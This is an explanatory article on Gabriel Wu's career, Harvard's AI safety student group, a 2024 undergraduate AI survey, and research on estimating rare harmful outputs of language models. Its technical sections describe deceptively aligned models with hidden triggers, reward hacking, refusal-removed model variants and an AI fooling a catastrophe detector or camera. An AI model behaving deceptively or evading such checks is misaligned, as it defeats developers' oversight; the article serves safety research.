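# Gabriel Wu: rare-output estimation, honesty training and student AI safety groups

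## Gabriel Wu's career and the Harvard AI safety student group

Gabriel Wu is an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. He and Jacob Hilton wrote a 2024 paper on estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in testing. His 2025 Harvard thesis is on a related problem, and at OpenAI he has helped train models to confess when they misbehave. As a student he also directed Harvard's AI safety group and led a survey of how undergraduates use AI. He did most of this work with others.

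Wu has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Harvard, according to MATS, a research training programme where he is now a mentor. His undergraduate home page listed AI safety alongside complexity theory, combinatorics, competitive programming and "amateur philosophy". The earliest paper on his own list, written in 2023 with Sumegha Garg and Madhu Sudan, is about codes that protect data against errors. He worked with Hilton as a visiting researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, and wrote his thesis under the computer scientist Sitan Chen.

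By January 2026 he was at OpenAI, where he co-wrote *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). CAIA, which hosted a talk by him at Caltech the following month, describes his job as training models to follow human instructions more reliably. MATS lists him among its OpenAI mentors, though it describes the list as tentative (*OpenAI Safety Team*). The programme lasts twelve weeks and, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, had taken 446 fellows in four years.

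Wu described his turn towards AI safety to a reporter for *Strategic Planning*, Harvard Magazine's March 2024 profile of his fellow student Naomi Bashkansky. He recalled telling her the year before that he could not see himself leaving the path towards an academic career for more hands-on safety work. Bashkansky replied that academia might be more comfortable, but that "it's your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to make change to do so. She reasoned that they were good at computer science, at a leading university, and starting out just as machine learning was taking off, which gave them an unusual chance to influence it. By the time the article came out, Wu was directing the student group and planning a career in AI safety, though it is unclear from the profile whether that conversation settled the matter.

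### The student group

Alexander Davies founded the group as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022, while he was an undergraduate. He was still director in March 2023, with Max Nadeau as deputy, according to the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. A year later, Wu was running the group, by then called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). A philanthropic donor paid for its office and operations, and Harvard had not yet recognised it as an official student organisation.

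The best-documented term, autumn 2022, was therefore run by the early organisers. They described it, including what went wrong, in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. At the start of the term, the group consisted of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read alignment papers. The organisers then advertised an introductory reading group, which they called a fellowship, jointly with a new sister group at MIT. Over 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly sections, but fewer than half of those, about 60, were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. These figures combine the two universities. Attrition was much worse at MIT, where the programme started later and had no office, so Harvard's retention rate was presumably higher than the combined one.

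HAIST had participants do the readings during meetings, whereas most reading groups assign them beforehand. The organisers adapted a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, extending it from seven weeks of ninety-minute meetings to ten weeks of two-hour meetings, with food and printed texts. Reading in the meetings meant that everyone had done the reading and had it fresh in mind for the discussion. The organisers thought this made comprehension and discussion much better, though they give no measurements. In their guide to the adapted course, *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, they acknowledge that the format is harder on slow readers.

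The organisers also used the sections to test the syllabus. If the groups that met early in the week got little out of a text, the organisers replaced it before the later groups met, and sometimes they gave sections different texts to compare. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic. The organisers recruited through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science courses and through friends of friends. They presented alignment first as an interesting technical problem and second as an ethically important one. It was a mistake to leave interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, until weeks seven and eight, because participants often named it as their favourite part and many had left by then.

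Much of this design was still in place in spring 2026, when the technical course ran for eight weeks, with one two-hour meeting a week, a meal, and facilitators who had research experience. Applicants had to know the basics of machine learning. The group gets over a hundred applicants a semester and accepts about half, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Those figures may be old, since the same page lists past rounds only up to autumn 2023. A parallel course covers policy, including how regulators could audit advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

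People who finish either course can apply to become members. Members get weekly research discussions, 24-hour office access, weekend workshops and talks by visiting researchers. The group had 35 Harvard and MIT students as members in March 2023 and about 60 undergraduates and graduate students in March 2024. The AI Safety Student Team's undated *AISST Membership Application* gives the number as around 95, from the college and several graduate schools.

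The main record of research produced while Wu was director is the AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), which reports over 24 technical papers and governance works since 1 June 2024. Undergraduates worked on some of the more striking ones. Rowan Wang, who had three years of college left, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers", which divert a model's output when harmful patterns appear in its internal computations. Cole Salvador was the sole author of a proposal to require large AI projects to get a government regulator's permission to go ahead.

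But the total includes anything that any member published. The members included Samuel Marks, a former postdoc who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a Harvard postdoc, three of whose papers are about processing MRI scans. It is hard to believe that these two needed a student group to publish. The list is decent evidence that AISST had attracted serious researchers by 2024, but very weak evidence that it helped them become serious researchers.

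The group's effect on careers can't be judged from AISST's counts of applicants, members and papers either, because they don't show what similar students did without the group. Organisers at the University of British Columbia also had trouble measuring their results. About 50 people took part in their group's first year of programmes and more than 150 joined its online workspace, but the founders admit in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that their goals were loosely specified, "making it hard to measure success".

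*Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of a three-day weekend workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups ran in March 2026. The student arrived sceptical that drastic change was close and left thinking there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research soon. The student still planned to go to graduate school, but was less sure how much good it would do.

### What organisers elsewhere advise

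Wu seems to have stayed out of the discussion of how to run such groups. His posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers publish, are about probability. In *A Butterfly's View of Probability* he uses chaos theory to ask whether chance can be a property of the world and not just of someone's knowledge of it, and *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) presents the paper with Hilton. (Gabriel Mukobi, who was co-president of Stanford's alignment group, is a different person; AISST's pages call Wu "Gabe", which does not help.)

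In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, the organisers count more than 15 members placed in paid fellowships and full-time roles, which they attribute to spending their time on a few exceptional people. Their fellows often skipped the assigned texts, and their technical sections ended at about half their starting size. They are considering moving the reading back into the meeting, which is the Harvard practice.

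Their main advice is harder to assess. They observe that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. That may mean they are good at spotting talent, or equally that these people were already on their way. They also call their selection noisy and say they missed several great applicants in the autumn because they had too few places, which is in tension with concentrating effort on a chosen few.

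*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, posted in early 2025, gives a sharper version of the same advice, based on how soon advanced AI will arrive. It argues that once AI can do nearly all remote work, it will also do the alignment research, so training human researchers is useful only if they can contribute before then. It recommends that groups favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and that organisers who do useful research themselves not give it up to run a club.

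One reader replied that this overrates graduate students, because people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and undergraduates may be the better choice over two years. Another went further than the original post and regretted much of the time they had spent starting a club in college, because direct work had turned out to matter more.

The deadline argument is sound if its premise about timing holds, but by itself it favours anyone who can do good research soon, not graduate students in particular. Wu, who published with ARC as an undergraduate, is a fair example of the reader's point. Georgia Tech's organisers faced this choice in autumn 2025, when places were short, and accepted 18 of 67 undergraduates and 18 of 34 master's students for the technical course. In spring, with fewer applicants, they accepted about three quarters of each.

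### The 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates

In April 2024 Wu and three other students ran a survey for the Harvard Undergraduate Association, the student government. Wu and one of the others, his deputy director Nikola Jurković, were from AISST. The team advertised the survey by email to all undergraduates and gave $10 gift cards to 100 random respondents. Between 18 and 24 April, 326 students answered. The survey included a statement about alien abduction with an instruction to pick a particular answer. The team excluded everyone who didn't follow the instruction, which left 273 respondents.

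Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, found that 87.5% of the undergraduates surveyed used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media. Over 95% of the users used ChatGPT. About a quarter of users said that because of AI they went to office hours less, asked course staff for help less, or did less of the required reading, though very few skipped lectures. About 30% of users paid for a subscription. The share was 40% among students without financial aid and 20% among those with it. Hirabayashi and colleagues recommended that Harvard give everyone access to a paid plan.

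Around 45% of respondents worried that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was roughly the same among those heading for finance, research or politics. About 40% expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years. A similar share agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That survey item was copied word for word from a public statement by the Center for AI Safety. When students named their biggest concerns in their own words, however, 44 answers were about job loss and only 9 about extinction.

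The 40% is probably somewhat high in any case. The authors report that computer science students were over-represented but judged that this did not much affect the results. That is doubtful for the extinction question, because they also found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement (p = 0.005). The figures on everyday use look more reliable, although people who use AI a lot may also be more likely to open a survey about it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College the following winter, recruited in much the same way, by email with a lottery for gift cards, and has the same problem.

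More than half of the Harvard respondents wanted more classes on the future impact of AI. That spring, Wu had similarly complained to Harvard Magazine that no class at Harvard dealt with AI safety as his group understood it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist and one of Wu's co-authors at OpenAI, has since taught the university's first AI safety course, which its head teaching assistant describes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

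### The problem behind the research

Wu's technical work starts from a weakness in ordinary testing. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token should come next. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developers adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, this can lead to reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by giving an answer that only looks correct to the grader.

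Testing a model on a sample of inputs can miss rare failures. If a model fails badly on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of catching the failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rare worst-case behaviour will still occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day.

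A failure that is rare on the inputs a model was trained on could also become much more common in use, where the inputs may be different. This difference is called distribution shift. Wu and Hilton (2024) start from this worry in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which the model misbehaves and train on those, but this only works on the failures they find.

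Failures may be very hard to find if a model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being trained or tested. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could run such a model for years and see nothing wrong, and a search for bad inputs would succeed only if it found one that the model treats as evidence of that date. At ARC and in his thesis, Wu worked on estimating the probability of a failure without observing one. The OpenAI work relies on the model to report on itself in a separate confession, written after its answer and rewarded separately in training.

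## Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs

Wu and Hilton's name for the problem of estimating rare outputs is low probability estimation. Their paper on it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Let $M$ be a model that turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$. Let $D$ be an input distribution, a precise rule saying how likely each possible input is. And let $C$ be a check that returns 1 if an output is of the bad kind and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

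$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the probability that an input drawn from $D$ leads to a bad output.

The setup is general enough for the check to use another language model. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model writing buggy code, where the check sends GPT-4 the code with a question about whether it contains bugs, and returns 1 if the reply ends in "yes". The input distribution $D$ can also be the output of another model. To catch a deceptively aligned model, $D$ would have to give some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in use.

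Wu and Hilton tested a much simpler case. The input is a string of tokens and the output is the single next token. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature 0 it outputs the token with the highest logit. The model is then deterministic, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton choose a target token $t$ and estimate $\Pr[M(x) = t]$, the probability that $t$ has the highest logit.

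The obvious method, drawing $n$ inputs and counting how many produce $t$, almost always gives zero when the true probability is far below $1/n$. At 95% confidence, a count of zero rules out only probabilities above about $3/n$, so a million samples that never produce $t$ can't distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a trillion.

### Sampling where the event is common

Importance sampling means drawing samples where the rare event is common, then reweighting them to recover its true probability. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one, then

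$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and half the samples from the new distribution are hits. In the simplest case, every input that triggers the event is 500,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, so each hit counts as two in a million. Half the samples count as two in a million and half as zero, and the average is one in a million, as it should be. A hundred samples give this answer to within about 10%. Naive sampling would need about a hundred million for the same precision.

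The difficulty is finding a good $q$. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of doing so.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token separately. If the original distribution picks the token at position $i$ from $p_i$, ITGIS picks it from

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

The score $s_i$ estimates how much a token in position $i$ raises the target's logit, averaged over many inputs. It is computed from the gradient, which linearly approximates the effect of swapping one token for another. $T$ controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring tokens. With a low $T$, more of the sampled inputs produce the target output, but the sampler may miss other kinds of input that also produce it.

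ITGIS scores tokens one at a time, so it fails when combinations of tokens matter. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same, no token raises it on its own, and ITGIS has no token to sample more often.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

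Drawing from this distribution directly would require summing over every possible input, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the change under a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to $q(x)$ in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training.

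### Extrapolating from activations

ITGIS and MHIS both have to find inputs that produce the target. Activation extrapolation can work without such inputs because it fits a probability distribution to a model's activations or output scores, then uses the distribution's tail to estimate the rare event's probability.

Wu and Hilton included the simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), as a baseline. On each sampled input, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It treats this gap as normally distributed, estimates its mean and standard deviation, and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero.

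Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activations just before the model converts them into logits and rescales them. It then splits each sample into two uncorrelated parts: $a$, which lies along one chosen direction, and $b$, which is everything else. The direction is that of the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the model output $t$. QLD then applies a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a known reason to link them. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, any $a$ can be combined with any $b$, so $n$ real samples yield $n^2$ synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the model output $t$. By sorting the $a$ parts first, QLD can compute this fraction without checking every pair.

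QLD improves most on naive sampling when the rarity is split evenly between the two parts. Suppose the model outputs $t$ only when $a$ and $b$ are both in the most extreme ten-thousandth of their distributions. If they are independent, the probability is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$, and naive sampling needs about $10^8$ samples to produce $t$ once. In $10^4$ samples, one extreme $a$ and one extreme $b$ are expected, almost certainly on different inputs. QLD recombines the samples into $10^8$ pairs, one of which produces $t$, so the estimate is $10^{-8}$. The advantage shrinks when the split is uneven. If the required $a$ turns up once in ten samples and the required $b$ once in ten million, QLD needs about ten million samples.

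### The experiments

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers, which are tiny by current standards, and on 8 input distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Python tokens ending in a colon, and another produces the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. For each combination of model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use the equivalent of $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) model calls per target. At that budget, naive sampling has about an even chance of producing the most common targets at least once and almost no chance of producing the rarest.

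Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. A target with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times on average in that many samples, so the measured probabilities of the rarest targets could easily be off by half. This error matters little when the methods being tested are often wrong by a factor of ten, but it would matter for comparing much more accurate methods.

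Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio, so an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 whether the true probability is $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-6}$. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. (ARC's post about the paper inverts the fraction, which would penalise overestimates more than underestimates.) An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula $ax^c + b$, choosing the constants to minimise the loss.

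The table gives the average losses for the 4-layer model. For each loss, the last column shows the factor by which a method would have to overestimate every probability to get the same loss.

| Method | Average loss | Equivalent overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.62 | 36 times |
| GLD | 2.48 | 31 times |
| QLD | 2.16 | 23 times |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 18 times |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 11 times |

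The constant guess represents naive sampling, which effectively gives the same answer for every target after the adjustment. GLD is barely better than the constant guess. On average, both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size, though the results vary considerably between input distributions and even the best method is far from precise.

ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS takes into account.

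More samples did not fix QLD's estimates, because most of the error comes from the presumption of independence rather than from chance. Extra data makes QLD converge more tightly on the wrong number. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, if $a$ and $b$ are never extreme on the same input, QLD will still pair an extreme $a$ with an extreme $b$ and count an event that never happens.

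*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up in the same setting, shows that the ranking of methods depends partly on how they are scored. Parulekar and Liu object that Wu and Hilton's adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real audit. The objection is fair, because importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns zero, and the adjustment turns those zeros into a sensible guess. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

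They also propose a new estimator that breaks one rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one activation in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then after eight steps the probability is $10^{-8}$. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others, and shifts the copies at random while keeping them typical of the model. It still relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so any error in the fit carries over to its estimates.

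When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, QLD could perform best, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the probability of a catastrophic failure is safer than underestimating it, but QLD's overestimates provide little assurance because they come from a false assumption and their size is unknown.

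ARC did not try more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which might have widened sampling's lead over extrapolation. It was more interested in extrapolation, even though extrapolation performed worse.

### From single tokens to whole answers

ARC's post describes two main limits of the experiments. First, every input distribution picked each token independently, so the one made of English words produced incoherent text. ITGIS requires this independence by definition, and it made MHIS much easier to run, while GLD and QLD work with any inputs. Second, every output was a single token at temperature 0. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, but the failures people worry about require long stretches of text or a series of actions.

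Most of the estimators published in 2026 handle longer outputs by treating the model's answer as random instead of the prompt. They fix the prompt and sample each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it, as chatbots usually do. They then estimate the probability that this prompt gets a harmful answer, using a judge (a model that scores another model's answers) to determine what counts as harmful. This setup suits importance sampling because the probability of any answer can be computed from the model's token probabilities. But the estimate doesn't cover prompts that nobody thought to test, including any that would make a deceptively aligned model misbehave.

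Angell and colleagues first show that testing a model only at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely token, misses many harmful responses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

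To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. If the two models differ too much, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic, so the method can mix the two models' probabilities or switch to the original model partway through an answer. Its estimates match those from naive sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs only 500 samples for probabilities of around $10^{-4}$, where naive sampling would usually produce no harmful answers in 500 tries.

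Rewording a request can also greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The lower estimate deserves little trust, because Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 naive samples per request, and they left out requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. The evidence for the method's accuracy therefore stops at around $10^{-4}$, whereas Wu and Hilton could check probabilities down to $10^{-9}$ on their tiny models.

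In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use a less safe version of a model, but extrapolate from it. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request. When the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. They extend this line to the original model to estimate its compliance rate.

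By their measure, extrapolation needs up to 30 times fewer sampled answers than naive sampling, and it beats importance sampling. But they measure only how well a method separates prompts that get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from prompts that get none, so a method could score perfectly and still get every probability wrong by a factor of ten. Their version of importance sampling also draws from the unsafe model without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the error, so the comparison probably favors extrapolation too much. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and they say it may not hold elsewhere.

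Other methods don't need an unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk like the one in MHIS, but over answers instead of prompts. They cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version based on how unusual it is. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes something very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the walk reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling did. Some estimates of the lowest probabilities still changed considerably when they doubled the length of the walk, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude. Many of the least readable stories consisted of a syllable repeated dozens of times.

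In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but stop at intervals to move effort towards promising answers. They group the unfinished answers by where the model's activations suggest each is heading, then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. The copies split their group's weight, so one unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 might become ten with a weight of 1/1,000 each. Because each group's total weight stays the same, a bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but still right on average.

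*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* comes closest to removing both of Wu and Hilton's limits. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) return to random prompts but use whole answers as outputs. They use a small second model to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. The same numbers determine every token, so the tokens are not independent. They then use a chain of thresholds, as Parulekar and Liu do, to estimate how often a model's answer runs past 20,000 tokens, which wastes a great deal of computing. The method uses only the answers, so it works on commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$, from 3,700 answers. Naive sampling would have produced about one hit in that many answers, so the method only modestly reduces the number of samples needed at this level of rarity.

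The prompts are strings of tokens picked by a formula, and few users would type anything like them. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the failure happens in use.

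## Estimating from a network's internals: ARC's programme and Wu's thesis

Activation extrapolation performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but ARC was more interested in extrapolation, mainly because of how developers could use its estimates. If an estimate varies smoothly with a model's weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it, which should make the failure rarer. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that doing this with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, which is limited to failures that somebody can trigger. Extrapolation needs no triggering input, so lowering its estimate might remove failures that no search would find.

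Hilton described how this might work in an October 2025 talk. Suppose testers write fake news articles to trigger the model that misbehaves in 2032, but the articles fail. They could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination would work. An estimator that looks inside the network might find three neurons that each detect one correct detail, and calculate that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, without anyone having to find an input that makes them do so. A listener asked how testers would think of the right distribution to begin with. Randomising only partly answers this, because it covers details that testers know they might get wrong, but not kinds of trigger they haven't thought of.

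### A case where search fails

The clearest argument for estimating without searching comes from cryptography. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and one particular output counts as a failure, importance sampling can't help because it will never find an input that causes the failure. But if the hash behaves like a random string, the probability of that output is $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

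So estimation can be easy even when search is infeasible. The estimate for SHA-256 is easy because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that treating the output as random works. This may not work for a trained network, because training builds structure into it, and a deceptively aligned model's misbehaviour would be part of that structure.

A correct probability can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input has the same hash as a secret password. The probability of misbehaviour on random inputs would be about $10^{-77}$, but anyone who knew the password could trigger it at will. Hilton raised the possibility that testers could define the input distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, and have the estimator work from that definition.

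### Deductive estimates

Extrapolation as Wu and Hilton tested it still runs the model on samples and looks only at its last layer. ARC's larger aim is a deductive estimate, which is calculated from a network's structure instead of from its behaviour on sampled inputs. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, his undergraduate thesis, explains the difference with a circuit that takes $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. Suppose someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary statistical reasoning concludes that the circuit nearly always returns 1. A deductive estimator that has no information about how the circuit works starts at one half, and corrects only the 100 cases it has seen:

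$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(2^n - 100) + 100}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{50}{2^n}.$$

For a large $n$, this is still almost exactly one half. That is less perverse than it seems, because estimating from samples means assuming, without a reason, that unseen inputs are like the seen ones, which is false for a deceptively aligned model.

To do better, the estimator needs arguments about structure. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC set out this idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), where they imagined a universal estimator that takes any formally defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians often reason this way.

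One of Wu's examples is estimating the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) below 1,000. A number near 1,000 is prime with probability $1/\ln 1000$, or roughly one in seven. Under the presumption of independence, $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime with probability $1/(\ln 1000)^2$, which gives about 21 pairs. A first argument is that if $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is also odd, which doubles the estimate to 42. A second is that if $n$ isn't divisible by 3, $n+2$ is divisible by 3 half the time rather than a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to 31, compared with the true number of 35.

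Wu's other example, counting completed Sudoku grids, produces estimates that are far too low. A valid grid has to satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and box. If they were independent, there would be about 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$, so the second estimate is too low by a factor of more than $10^{17}$, and one could not tell this from the calculation itself. Wu acknowledges that deductive estimates often have no provable bound on their error, which is a serious drawback in a method meant to certify that something almost never happens.

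### What the estimates are for

Wu's thesis describes a use for such estimates that Xu proposed in 2024. In the example, an AI research assistant reads project descriptions and proposes actions. Almost all of the actions are harmless, but the developers fear that on rare inputs it will propose something catastrophic, such as releasing a biological weapon. They have a catastrophe detector for actions that would cause large-scale harm, and a wide distribution of possible projects. They estimate how often the assistant would set off the detector on projects from this distribution, and could then train the assistant to lower the estimate.

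The proposal needs strong assumptions. The detector has to be perfectly reliable, and its only drawback can be that it takes too much computation to run on every action. Wu suggests using a weaker model that developers trust and giving it a very long time to think. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) concedes that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. The input distribution also has to be very wide, so it will include bizarre inputs on which even a well-meaning model might do harm by accident. Wu notes that the definition of catastrophe would have to be demanding enough to exclude such accidents. He makes these assumptions to isolate the theoretical difficulty, and says a full solution would have to justify them or do without them.

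Wu defines alignment problems fairly narrowly, as those caused by AI systems "intentionally" taking actions they know their developers would disapprove of. He expects these problems to get worse as models become more capable, because they will be better at not getting caught. He also doubts that interpretability will be enough, because current techniques often require people to understand the concepts a network uses, and future systems may reason in concepts that people can't follow. A deductive estimate would avoid this difficulty because an algorithm would process the explanation, which could be as large as the network itself, but nobody could look at the explanation and notice that something was missing.

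Wu describes a second use, mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose developers train an AI to guard a diamond, and reward it when a camera shows the diamond still in its vault. On an unfamiliar input, the AI might propose letting the diamond go and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The developers would look for an explanation of why the AI's plans did well in training, then reject the new plan if that explanation doesn't predict its success. Wu notes that this would also reject harmless plans that use a new security technique. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from 2026, an ARC researcher calls the idea "mostly on the back burner" and can't say how it would work.

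### Following a distribution through a network

The thesis focuses on a type of deductive estimate that suits neural networks, the Deduction-Projection Estimator. This estimator alternates between a deduction step, which is an exact calculation, and a projection step, which replaces the result with the closest match from a simpler family because the exact result may be too complicated to work with. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the calculation might be too long to carry out.

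Wu's main example is covariance propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in their 2022 paper. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The MLP is a simple network that alternates between linear layers and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At each layer, the method describes the activations by their means $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ of their variances and covariances.

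Linear layers are easy. If a layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $A$ and adds $b$, the new mean is $A\mu + b$ and the new covariance is $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and the distribution stays normal. For a ReLU, an activation with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ has the new mean

$$\mu_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) + \sigma_j\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

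where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. An activation with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, for example, is positive about 2% of the time, and its average after the ReLU is about 0.0085. The covariances after a ReLU have no such simple formula. Wu would calculate them numerically, one pair of activations at a time.

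After the ReLU, the activations are no longer normally distributed, because every negative value has become zero. The projection step replaces their distribution with the normal distribution that has the same means and covariances, and the method moves on to the next layer. At the end it reads off the mean of the output.

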